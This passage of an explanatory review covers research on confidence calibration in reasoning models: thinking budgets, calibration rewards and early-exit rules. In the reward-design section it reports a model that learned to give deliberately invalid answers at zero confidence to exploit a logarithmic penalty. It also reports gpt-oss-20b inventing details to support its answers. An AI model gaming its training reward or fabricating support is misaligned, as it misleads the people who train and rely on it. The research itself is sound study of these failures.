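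| Questions | Stated confidence, no trace: accuracy | AUROC | Stated confidence, 220 tokens: accuracy | AUROC | Semantic entropy: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | 0.56 | 55% | 0.72 | 37% | 0.88 |
| Factual | 51% | 0.66 | 53% | 0.84 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 27% | 0.59 | 56% | 0.73 | 25% | 0.86 |

Without a reasoning trace, stated confidence was only slightly better than guessing at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. A short trace improved it a lot, even on factual questions, where accuracy hardly changed. With a trace of about 3,400 tokens, the AUROC over all questions was 0.85.

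The ranking improved, but the model remained badly calibrated. With a few hundred tokens, its average confidence was about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. At 63% accuracy, its overall average confidence was therefore about 0.63 × 95 + 0.37 × 80 = 89%, or 26 points above its accuracy. ECE can't be smaller than that gap.

Part of the gain may come from prompting the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. A model that used the same number of tokens only to work on the question might improve less. The questions also range from grade-school problems to AIME, so a longer trace may mostly help the model separate hard questions from easy ones.

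### Can another model read the confidence from the trace?

Podolak and Verma suspected that the stated percentage just summarizes the alternatives in the trace. To test this, they gave DeepSeek's traces to GPT-4o-mini, which acted as a reader:

1. The reader lists every candidate answer in the trace. In one trace about the location of the Fitzwilliam Museum, the model considers London and Oxford before settling on Cambridge, so the list would contain all three.
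2. The reader predicts which candidate DeepSeek will give, by choosing a letter.
3. The entropy of the reader's probabilities over the letters serves as the uncertainty score.

When the reader was given 3,400 tokens of the trace, its score had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. When it was given no trace, its score was only weakly related to DeepSeek's stated confidence.

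Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no direct access to its uncertainty and has to write out the alternatives first. The evidence is better for the second claim than for the first. The two scores perform equally well, but their rank correlation was only 0.57, so they aren't the same signal. The instructions for step 1 also asked for the correct answer to be on the list, which may have raised the reader's entropy on wrong traces by giving it an extra option. Semantic entropy reached 0.88 without any traces, so the model's output distribution already separated right answers from wrong ones before any reasoning, although its percentage didn't reflect this.

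The probability a model assigns to its answer also changes with its token budget. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, gave the same model and another 32-billion-parameter model, s1, between 500 and 8,000 tokens on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The average probability of correct answers rose with the budget. When the system released only answers with a probability above 0.95, small budgets produced few answers but very accurate ones. Larger budgets produced more answers, sometimes with lower accuracy. On such problems, a trace cut off after 500 tokens has often not reached a result, so a low probability at that budget may only mean that the model hasn't finished.

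### Higher effort in Claude and o3-mini

Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five benchmarks, and asked the models to state their confidence each time. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by more.

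A single tendency could produce both results. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy, so

$$\Delta\mathrm{ECE}=\Delta\text{confidence}-\Delta\text{accuracy}$$

On GPQA, this would mean that average confidence rose by 10.8 − 5.5 = 5.3 points. If confidence rises by about that much on every benchmark, calibration improves where accuracy rises more and worsens where accuracy stalls. In that case, ECE mostly reflects whether the extra thinking helped to solve the questions.

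Mei and colleagues also separately analyzed the questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels. Accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so ECE equals average confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. The increase makes o3-mini's wrong answers more misleading to anyone who relies on its confidence, but the test can't show whether its confidence in right answers rose by more.

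### Rating the experts' confidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reach the most negative conclusion. They took 300 sentences from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists attach a label such as "medium confidence" to each finding. They removed the labels and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between low, medium, high and very high. On a scale from 0 to 3, the model's average label was 6% above the experts' with no thinking and 21.3% above it with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, rating the evidence that various substances cause cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

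The study shows that Gemini overstated the strength of scientific evidence more when it thought longer. This bias is different from the stated confidence measured in the other experiments, because the label here is the model's answer, and the model never reported how sure it was that the label was right. A model could think "high" is the most likely label, be only 40% sure of it, and have no way to express this.

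Accuracy also changed unevenly. On the climate sentences, it rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small thinking budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 sentences, each of these figures has a standard error of almost 3 points. Letting the model search the web raised accuracy to 88.3%, perhaps because it could find the original reports with their labels.

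### More thinking, fewer abstentions

When a model is allowed to reply "I don't know", its choice to answer is a crude sign of confidence. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the thinking budget of each of 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions. The models had no access to outside sources, and most of the prompts told them to answer only if they were sure.

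For most models, accuracy did not consistently improve, and wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b as their traces grew more than eightfold. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. The 25-point rise is stronger evidence than this percentage, because a new wrong answer can only replace an abstention or a right answer, and small models give few right answers on SimpleQA.

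More thinking doesn't always have this effect. Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 traces gave fewer wrong answers, mostly because they abstained instead and rarely because they found the right answer. Extra thinking therefore made some models more willing to answer and others less. The data can't show whether a model that answers more often has become more confident or requires less confidence before answering. Kumaran found that stated confidence was closely tied to willingness to answer, but didn't vary the thinking budget.

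Zhao and colleagues also describe traces in which gpt-oss-20b becomes more confident in an answer by inventing support for it. In one, "maybe in 2005" turns into "I am fairly sure it's 2005" after the model makes up supporting details. They report that wrong answers first appear 17.2% of the way through a high-effort trace, compared with 45.7% at low effort, and take this as a sign of confirmation bias. But if the high-effort trace is eight times as long, the wrong answer would appear after about three times as many tokens as at low effort, and its percentage would be lower only because more text follows it.

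They add a theorem about why accuracy stalls. Let $A^*$ be the correct answer to a question $x$, $\hat A$ the model's answer and $M$ the trained model. However long the model thinks without outside sources,

$$I(A^*;\hat A\mid x)\le I(A^*;M\mid x)$$

Thinking can't add information about a fact that training didn't supply. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, the chance of an error is at least

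$$1-\frac{I(A^*;M\mid x)+\ln 2}{\ln m}$$

For a birthday the model has no information about, $m$ is 365 and the bound is 88%. This bound is loose, since a random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time. The theorem limits accuracy but not calibration, because a model with no information about the birthday could output a confidence of 1/365 and be perfectly calibrated.

The pattern reverses when the model can look things up. On questions that require finding documents, GPT-5 mini with a search tool gave more correct answers (up from 41.2% to 53.0%) and fewer wrong ones (down from 16.6% to 8.0%) as its budget grew. Without search, accuracy stayed the same and wrong answers rose by more than 10 points.

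Models can also fail to abstain when a question has no answer because a necessary fact is missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) varied the reasoning budget of s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter model. As the budget increased, accuracy on answerable questions rose, but the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained stayed flat on one benchmark and fell on another. Models may still notice that a fact is missing. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of a trace, then kept reasoning. The study didn't vary the budget, so this only suggests that the later reasoning makes models less likely to abstain.

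### Thinking past the natural end

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly added "Wait" to keep three small models, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 traces, reasoning past the point where they would have stopped. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 82.2% at its natural length of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Splitting about 16,000 tokens among separate traces and taking a vote raised accuracy by 10.1 points over the natural length.

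After each "Wait", Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers from the same trace and measured their entropy, which was 0.23 at the natural length and 2.79 at 6,136 tokens. This entropy, $H(A\mid R,x)$, is the uncertainty that remains once the trace is written. It is normally close to zero because a finished trace commits the model to an answer, but forced thinking seems to undo that commitment.

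They explain the rise and fall in accuracy with a simple model. Answers are points on a line, the language model samples them from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, and the reward is a bell curve with variance $\sigma_r^2$ centered a distance $d$ away. The expected reward is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_\pi^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_\pi^2)}\right)$$

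This is highest when $\sigma_r^2+\sigma_\pi^2=d^2$. Up to that point, spreading the answers out helps because more of them land near the reward, but spreading them further hurts. Ghosal and colleagues therefore call the early gains an illusion. The model doesn't show that they are, because rechecking a calculation and fixing a mistake would also raise accuracy at first.

The entropy figures are also too large to reflect differences in final answers alone. If the model is still right 70% of the time, an average entropy of 2.79 nats would require more than 1,400 different wrong answers per question, even if all the wrong answers were equally likely. The measure probably also counts differences in wording, so a forced trace may make the model's answers vary more in form as well as in content. The drop in accuracy doesn't depend on this measure.

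### A second pass that looks for flaws

A model can also use extra thinking to check a finished trace. Mei and colleagues gave the first trace to a fresh copy of the same model, which had to state a new confidence in the original answer but could not change the answer. They tried three prompts. A neutral one asked the model to reason about its uncertainty, a critical one asked it to find flaws in the trace, and a third asked for flaws while hiding the confidence stated in the first pass.

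The neutral prompt made ECE slightly worse on average across o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the two critical prompts generally improved it, most of all on SimpleQA. But only DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became less overconfident. Claude, which had been the best calibrated of the three overall, became more overconfident, and the share of its answers given with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

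Asking a model to look for flaws may lower its confidence in every answer. That would improve the ECE of an overconfident model even if it found no real flaws. It would also explain why the prompt that hid the earlier confidence slightly worsened ECE on StrategyQA, where accuracy was higher. AUROC would help show whether confidence fell across the board or the model got better at judging which answers were wrong, but Mei and colleagues report only calibration errors. Neither a general drop nor better judgment explains Claude's rise.

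### Effort in newer models

*QuantSightBench* (2026) is the closest thing to a test of how reasoning effort affects calibration in newer models. Models forecast quantities by giving an interval that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Raising effort from low to high generally brought the share of intervals containing the true value closer to that probability and made the intervals more precise, though GPT-5.1 gained very little. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which includes unanswerable questions about videos, reports that reducing one model's reasoning budget barely changed its calibration score.

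On factual recall, results now differ very little between the highest effort settings. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 66% of the questions correctly at extra high effort and 67% at maximum. Effort can matter more at lower settings. In an earlier Artificial Analysis dataset, Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 47.1% at low effort to 55.9% at high. These figures don't establish how effort affects confidence, because a score can stay the same when right and wrong answers increase equally, and accuracy alone doesn't measure how often the model guessed.

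More reasoning effort can raise or lower a model's accuracy. On 200 questions about images of physical apparatus in *CaveBench* (2026), high effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. A model can also improve overall but fail tasks it solved with less effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that when effort went from low to medium, the model Inkling solved 21 new tasks but failed all four attempts at each of five tasks it had solved at low effort. Confidence measured at one effort level may therefore apply to a different answer from the one the model gives at another.

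### Why do the studies disagree?

Some of the conflict is explained by the difference between recalling a fact and deriving an answer. Longer thinking can produce new evidence about a calculation, but on a factual question it mostly revisits information the model already has. This explanation fits the results for GPQA, SimpleQA and search. It doesn't fit Podolak and Verma's results on factual questions, where accuracy stayed flat but stated confidence became much more informative.

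Forcing the model to think longer doesn't explain that exception either, because Podolak and Verma also used "Wait" to extend traces. How much the model already reasons at the starting point probably matters more. Podolak and Verma saw the largest gains between no trace and a few hundred tokens, when the model first writes down competing answers. Mei and colleagues started from low effort, where the model already reasons, so it may already have made those gains. Yoon and colleagues' truncated traces complicate this explanation, because calibration on factual questions kept improving until the natural end of the trace.

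Beyond that point, extra text may mainly support an answer the model has already chosen. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call this hypothesis lock-in. The first lines favor one answer, and every later line is conditioned on them. The idea is plausible, but their data support it only weakly. They tested an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 47 trick questions, and its ECE fell from 0.104 to 0.015 between light and heavy reasoning. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget, which is impossible with an ECE that low.

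The choice of measure could account for much of the rest. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right and the other 40 wrong. At low effort it states 80% for everything. At high effort it states 95% for the right answers and 87% for the wrong ones, a rise of 7 points on the wrong answers, as in o3-mini:

| Effort | Confidence, right answers | Confidence, wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
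| Low | 80% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| High | 95% | 87% | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Mei and colleagues measured calibration and would call this harm, while Podolak and Verma measured AUROC and would call it a large improvement. Both conclusions would be correct, but neither study reports the other's measure across budgets, so it isn't known how often real models behave this way. In the example, a 90% confidence cut-off separates right from wrong answers perfectly at high effort but rejects every answer at low effort, so anyone who changes the effort setting has to reset the cut-off.

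## Can training make a reasoning model's confidence more accurate?

Developers can also make the training reward depend on the model's stated confidence. A binary reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a guess that is right 30% of the time gets 0.3 on average, whether the model says it is certain or says it is guessing.

### What binary rewards do to calibration

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a binary reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because its accuracy rose by 23 percentage points, to 63%. A model with that accuracy would also have an ECE of 0.37 if it claimed certainty every time. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

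In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the same split after training Qwen3-8B on mathematics. ECE fell slightly on mathematics, from 0.34 to 0.32, but rose from 0.47 to 0.52 on other tasks. So the training harmed calibration mainly on tasks where it didn't make the model more accurate.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests why this kind of training can't repair calibration by itself. It found that the probability of the token that gives the decision varied little, so reinforcement learning had few cautious traces to reinforce.

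The effect on ranking is less clear. The AUROC of Damani and colleagues' model fell from 0.54 to 0.50, but in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a rise from 0.64 to 0.78 for Qwen3-8B on mathematics. When they averaged over the probabilities of the digits the model might have written, instead of using the one number it did write, the trained model's AUROC rose to 0.86. In this case, the model ranked its answers well after training with binary rewards, but the number it wrote reflected only part of that ranking.

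### A reward for honest doubt

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model write a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracts the squared error of that confidence, the Brier score for one answer. With $o=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R=o-(q-o)^2$$

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb E[R]=p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

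The best report is $q=p$, which earns $p^2$. At $p=0.3$, claiming certainty earns 0.09 − 0.49 = −0.40, and the truthful report earns 0.09.

The reward doesn't encourage the model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the model gave a deliberately wrong answer to the greatest common divisor question and stated a confidence of 0, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its reward would be exactly 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right, given with confidence $p$, earns $p^2$ on average. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

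This depends on the penalty being bounded. With a logarithmic penalty, a right answer would receive $1+\ln q$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-q)$. Reporting the true probability would still be best for a given answer, but at $p=0.3$ the expected reward would be 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would still receive 0. The deliberate error has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. A larger bonus for correctness lowers that threshold, but no finite bonus removes the problem for very small $p$. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives more general conditions under which a reward can't be exploited this way.

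Damani and colleagues tried both penalties on a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give an invalid answer at zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%. With the squared penalty, it reached 34.4%. On HotpotQA, though, the logarithmic version was only slightly worse than RLCR, so training doesn't always lead the model to exploit the incentive to give invalid answers.

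### How well RLCR works

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on either 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many with necessary paragraphs removed, or 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset. "Classifier" is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the binary-reward model's answers are right.

| Training set and method | Same domain: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other domains: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
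|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, binary + classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Big-Math, binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Big-Math, binary + classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Big-Math, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

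RLCR loses almost no accuracy in its own domain and roughly halves the calibration error in others. Its ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA is less impressive than it looks, because its Brier score there was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.24 it would have scored by assigning 62% confidence to every answer. On mathematics, the separate classifier ranked answers better than RLCR did.

The binary-reward model was also never trained to state a confidence. The researchers got one by adding a sentence to the end of its output, so some of RLCR's advantage may come from training on the format. Prompting the binary-reward model to analyze its uncertainty first did not remove that advantage, since its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without that analysis still had an ECE of 0.09, using less than half its usual number of tokens.

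### Separating accuracy from calibration

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that a combined reward makes accuracy and calibration work against each other. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its right traces carry higher confidence than its wrong ones. Making the right traces more likely raises accuracy, but it also raises average confidence, which calibration needs to bring down. With $\phi$ for the confidence attached to a trace, $c$ for its average and $\ell$ for the calibration loss, they show that the inner product of the two gradients is

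$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(o,\phi)$$

This is negative when the model is overconfident, so a step that helps one objective hurts the other.

The proof treats accuracy as a fixed target inside the calibration loss, and I don't think the conclusion survives without that. Raising accuracy also closes the gap from the other side. If the loss is $(c-\mu)^2$, where $\mu$ is accuracy and is free to change, the inner product becomes

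$$2(c-\mu)\,\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(o)-\mathrm{Cov}(o,\phi)\bigr]$$

The covariance can't exceed the variance, because confidence lies between 0 and 1, so for an overconfident model this is never negative.

RLCR may have a different cost. At a given confidence $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one. That is 1.9 at $q=0.95$ but only 0.1 at $q=0.05$, so the model has little to gain from solving problems it expects to fail. (Standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group of traces, which cancels much of this.)

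Whatever the cause, Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, is simple. The reasoning and the answer get the binary reward, and the confidence tokens get a separate one:

$$R_{\text{conf}}=-\,|q-t|,\qquad t=\lambda\,\bar o+(1-\lambda)\,o$$

$\bar o$ is the share of right answers among the traces sampled for the question. Each reward updates only its own tokens. If six of eight traces are right and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the target is 0.875 for a right trace and 0.375 for a wrong one. The average $\bar o$ makes the target less noisy, while $o$ still gives right and wrong traces different targets.

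The absolute error is an odd choice because it isn't a proper scoring rule. If the model can't distinguish the correct traces among its eight, its best report is the more common target, 0.875, even though each trace has a 0.75 chance of being correct. With squared error, the best report would be 0.75.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Fan and colleagues later trained the same model with all three methods, three times each:

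| Reward | Ma, mathematics: accuracy | ECE | Fan, mathematics: accuracy | ECE | Fan, code: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 57.4% | 0.372 | 70.6% | 0.199 | 58.1% | 0.182 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 68.2% | 0.159 | 55.3% | 0.075 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 72.2% | 0.217 | 57.6% | 0.153 |

(The binary-reward model in the first column reached 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence.)

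DCPO remained more accurate than RLCR but was no longer better calibrated. RLCR also had the lower ECE when Fan and colleagues tested the mathematics models on code and the code models on mathematics. The absolute error might partly explain this.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep RLCR's combined reward but ask for a second number, the model's confidence $r$ that its reasoning is sound. The new reward subtracts a further penalty from RLCR's:

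$$\Omega=\begin{cases}0.4\,(q-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0.15\,r^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A right answer loses reward if the two confidences disagree, and a wrong answer loses reward if the model trusted its reasoning.

Training doesn't grade the reasoning, so $r$ is effectively a second report about the same outcome. The penalty also makes the truthful report slightly suboptimal. For example, if the model has no separate information about its reasoning and $p$ is 0.5, the best choice is $q=0.47$ and $r=0.34$. Slightly lowering the reported confidence should help an overconfident model, even if it has learned nothing about its reasoning.

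On Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, RL-ARC had an ECE of 0.18 on mathematics and 0.16 on other tasks, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 for RLCR. RL-ARC was also 1 to 2 points more accurate. On Qwen3-8B, the ECE on other tasks was 0.17 for RL-ARC and 0.22 for RLCR.

Lee and Lee ran a useful control in which they randomly shuffled the RL-ARC model's confidences among its answers. This keeps the spread of confidences but destroys any link between a confidence and its answer. On other tasks, shuffling raised ECE only from 0.16 to 0.19, compared with 0.50 for the binary-reward model. So about nine tenths of the improvement over binary rewards comes from stating lower confidences in general. Lee and Lee correctly conclude that a flatter distribution can't explain all of the improvement, but it explains most of it. The RL-ARC model's AUROC of 0.54 on those tasks, the same as RLCR's, is consistent with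 this.

### Several answers in one trace

RLCR gives one answer and one probability, which says nothing about the alternatives. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to write $K$ different answers in one trace, each with its own confidence. In one medical example, it lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. The reward counts the right answers and subtracts the average squared error of the confidences:

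$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}o_i-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-o_i)^2$$

With $K=1$ this is RLCR. They trained Qwen3-8B with $K=3$ and compared it with three separate samples from an RLCR model:

| Dataset | Method | Distinct right answers per set | Tokens per set | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) | RLCR, three samples | 0.65 | 1,378 | 55% | 0.02 |
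| | Three answers in one trace | 0.77 | 510 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs removed | RLCR, three samples | 0.22 | 1,782 | 17% | 0.13 |
| | Three answers in one trace | 0.27 | 622 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming (MBPP) | RLCR, three samples | 0.89 | 518 | 27% | 0.53 |
| | Three answers in one trace | 1.38 | 251 | 48% | 0.37 |

The model covers more correct answers with at most half the tokens. On medical diagnosis, however, its top answer is correct much less often.

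Each HotpotQA question has one right answer, and only about 27% of the sets of three answers contain it, so the three confidences should usually add up to far less than 1. The model tended to make them add up to 1, even after training. All three answers may also share an early mistake, as branches with the same beginning can, whatever reward is used in training.

### New tasks, ranking and larger models

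Calibration learned in one domain still transfers poorly to others. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with five calibration methods and tested it on 16 benchmarks. RLCR had an ECE of 0.14 on mathematics and 0.31 on general tasks, and DCPO had 0.12 and 0.32. Even within mathematics, RLCR's average confidence fell by only 9.7% from an easier benchmark to a harder one, while its accuracy fell by 39.1%.

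They blame the numbers the model starts out with. Before training, fewer than 5% of its stated confidences are below 0.5, and reinforcement learning can only reward what the model actually writes. If the model writes the value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient for that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected calibration reward for writing it and $J$ is the average over all values. A value that the model writes 1% of the time gets a gradient of at most 0.01, however good it would be.

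Their remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model on examples spread evenly over the whole range of confidence. Adding it before RLCR cut the ECE on general tasks from 0.31 to 0.18, but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT cut the ECE on general tasks from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

Two other approaches aim more directly at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes an approximation of AUROC in the training objective and reports gains in both accuracy and calibration for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, reserves two tokens and uses the probability of one relative to the other as the confidence, instead of a written number. It trains that probability directly by squared error. Because the probability can take any value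 between 0 and 1, a user can choose among 372 cut-offs on mathematics, compared with 15 for RLCR. In one training run, CREDO reached an AUROC of 0.93 and an ECE of 0.09 on mathematics. When trained on code and tested on mathematics, its ECE was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for RLCR. The probability does not appear in the text, so users would need the provider to supply it.

The evidence on RLCR, DCPO, RL-ARC and multi-answer training comes from models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Damani and colleagues capped responses at 4,096 tokens in mathematics and 1,536 on HotpotQA, a small fraction of what leading models can write. Fan and colleagues found that CREDO's advantage grew as model size increased from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which is encouraging, but leading models are much larger. Larger models could also be better at finding loopholes in a reward. Damani and colleagues suspect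 that whether a model learns to make deliberate errors depends partly on its size, but their toy experiment used only a 7-billion-parameter model.

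## When can a model stop thinking, or stop sampling, without losing accuracy?

A confidence score can also save tokens if a system checks it before the model finishes. The system can end a trace once the model seems to have reached its answer, or stop running new traces once the existing ones agree. Stopping early can affect accuracy only if the skipped tokens would have changed the answer.

### Stopping inside one trace

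Most exit rules run the same loop:

1. The model writes its trace until it reaches a checkpoint, such as the word "wait", the end of a paragraph or a fixed number of tokens.
2. The system copies the unfinished trace, adds the marker that ends the thinking, and asks for a trial answer.
3. A rule scores the trial answer.
4. If the score passes a threshold, the system returns the trial answer. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the model continues from the checkpoint.

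Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example from Qwen3-32B. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the model has to work out Allen's age in ten years. Allen is 99 now, so the answer is 109. The full trace took 1,060 tokens, and the trial answers changed along the way:

| Tokens of thinking | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
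|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

Stopping at 512 tokens would have halved the number of tokens used. But a rule that stops when two trial answers in a row agree would have stopped at 128 tokens and returned the wrong answer, 99, which is Allen's current age. Requiring three in a row would have avoided that mistake but saved only 36 tokens.

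### What the rules look for

DEER, published as *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2026), pauses at words like "wait", where the model tends to change direction, and checks the model's confidence in a trial answer. According to *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), it averages this confidence over the answer's tokens and stops the reasoning if the average is above a threshold. The score can be more informative at these points than at the end of a trace, because the model may not have settled on an answer yet.

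Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, do without the trial answer. Their method, EAT, adds the end-of-thinking marker and measures the entropy $E$ of the single next token, which costs about as much as generating one token. This entropy usually falls as the model reasons and then levels off. After each paragraph, EAT updates a running mean $M$ and then a running variance $V$:

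$$M\leftarrow(1-\alpha)M+\alpha E,\qquad V\leftarrow(1-\alpha)V+\alpha(E-M)^2$$

With $\alpha$ at about 0.2, the last few paragraphs count most. The model stops when $V$ falls below a threshold, meaning the entropy has stopped changing, whether it is high or low. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT used 12% to 22% fewer tokens without lowering accuracy. A second model can compute the entropy from the text of the trace, and a local model with 4 billion parameters worked for stopping Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This would be harder with newer Claude models, which return at most a summary of the trace.

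Other rules stop the model's thinking when several trial answers in a row match. They need only the model's text, but the model has to keep thinking after it first gives the right answer, until that answer has repeated enough times.

Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, ask the model to judge its own trace. Their method, DTSR, pauses at words of reflection if at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check. It shows the model the question and the trace so far, and asks for a score from 0 to 100 for whether the reasoning is sufficient. The exit threshold is 100, the top of the scale, because lower thresholds cost accuracy. They compared DTSR with DEER on five mathematics and science benchmarks:

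| Model | Full trace: accuracy | DEER: accuracy | Tokens saved | DTSR: accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 79.3% | 30% | 81.0% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4% | 83.0% | 24% | 84.8% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 23% | 84.6% | 29% |

DTSR saved more tokens than DEER on all three models and lost less accuracy. It also works on tasks such as programming, where the answer is too long for a trial version. There it cut the output by more than half with a small loss of accuracy.

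Saving tokens doesn't always save time. In the same study, DEER used 42% fewer tokens than full traces on MATH-500 but took 4.2 seconds per question, compared with 3.1 for full traces and 1.9 for DTSR. DEER's developers had measured 28% to 40% less waiting time. The two DEER results probably differ because of how the software runs the trial answers. When Dong and colleagues let trial answers reuse the stored computation for the trace, response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens.

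*ConCISE* (Qiao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adds the words "So I'm" after a step and sums the probabilities of next tokens that express certainty. The sum is close to zero before the model's first answer, still low when that answer appears, and 0.93 on average by the last recheck. The stopping rule ends the trace when the sum reaches 0.5. Qiao and colleagues use this rule to produce training data, and also insert confident phrases wherever the model starts to express doubt. Models fine-tuned on the resulting traces wrote up to about 50% less, and Qiao and colleagues report that accuracy remained high. The inserted phrases also shorten the traces, so these results can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone. The detector also measures how likely the model is to say it is certain, which may not match how often it is right.

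A probe on the model's hidden states can also trigger an exit, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. *LYNX* (2025) runs a similar probe during generation whenever one of a set of cue words appears.

### The confident wrong answer

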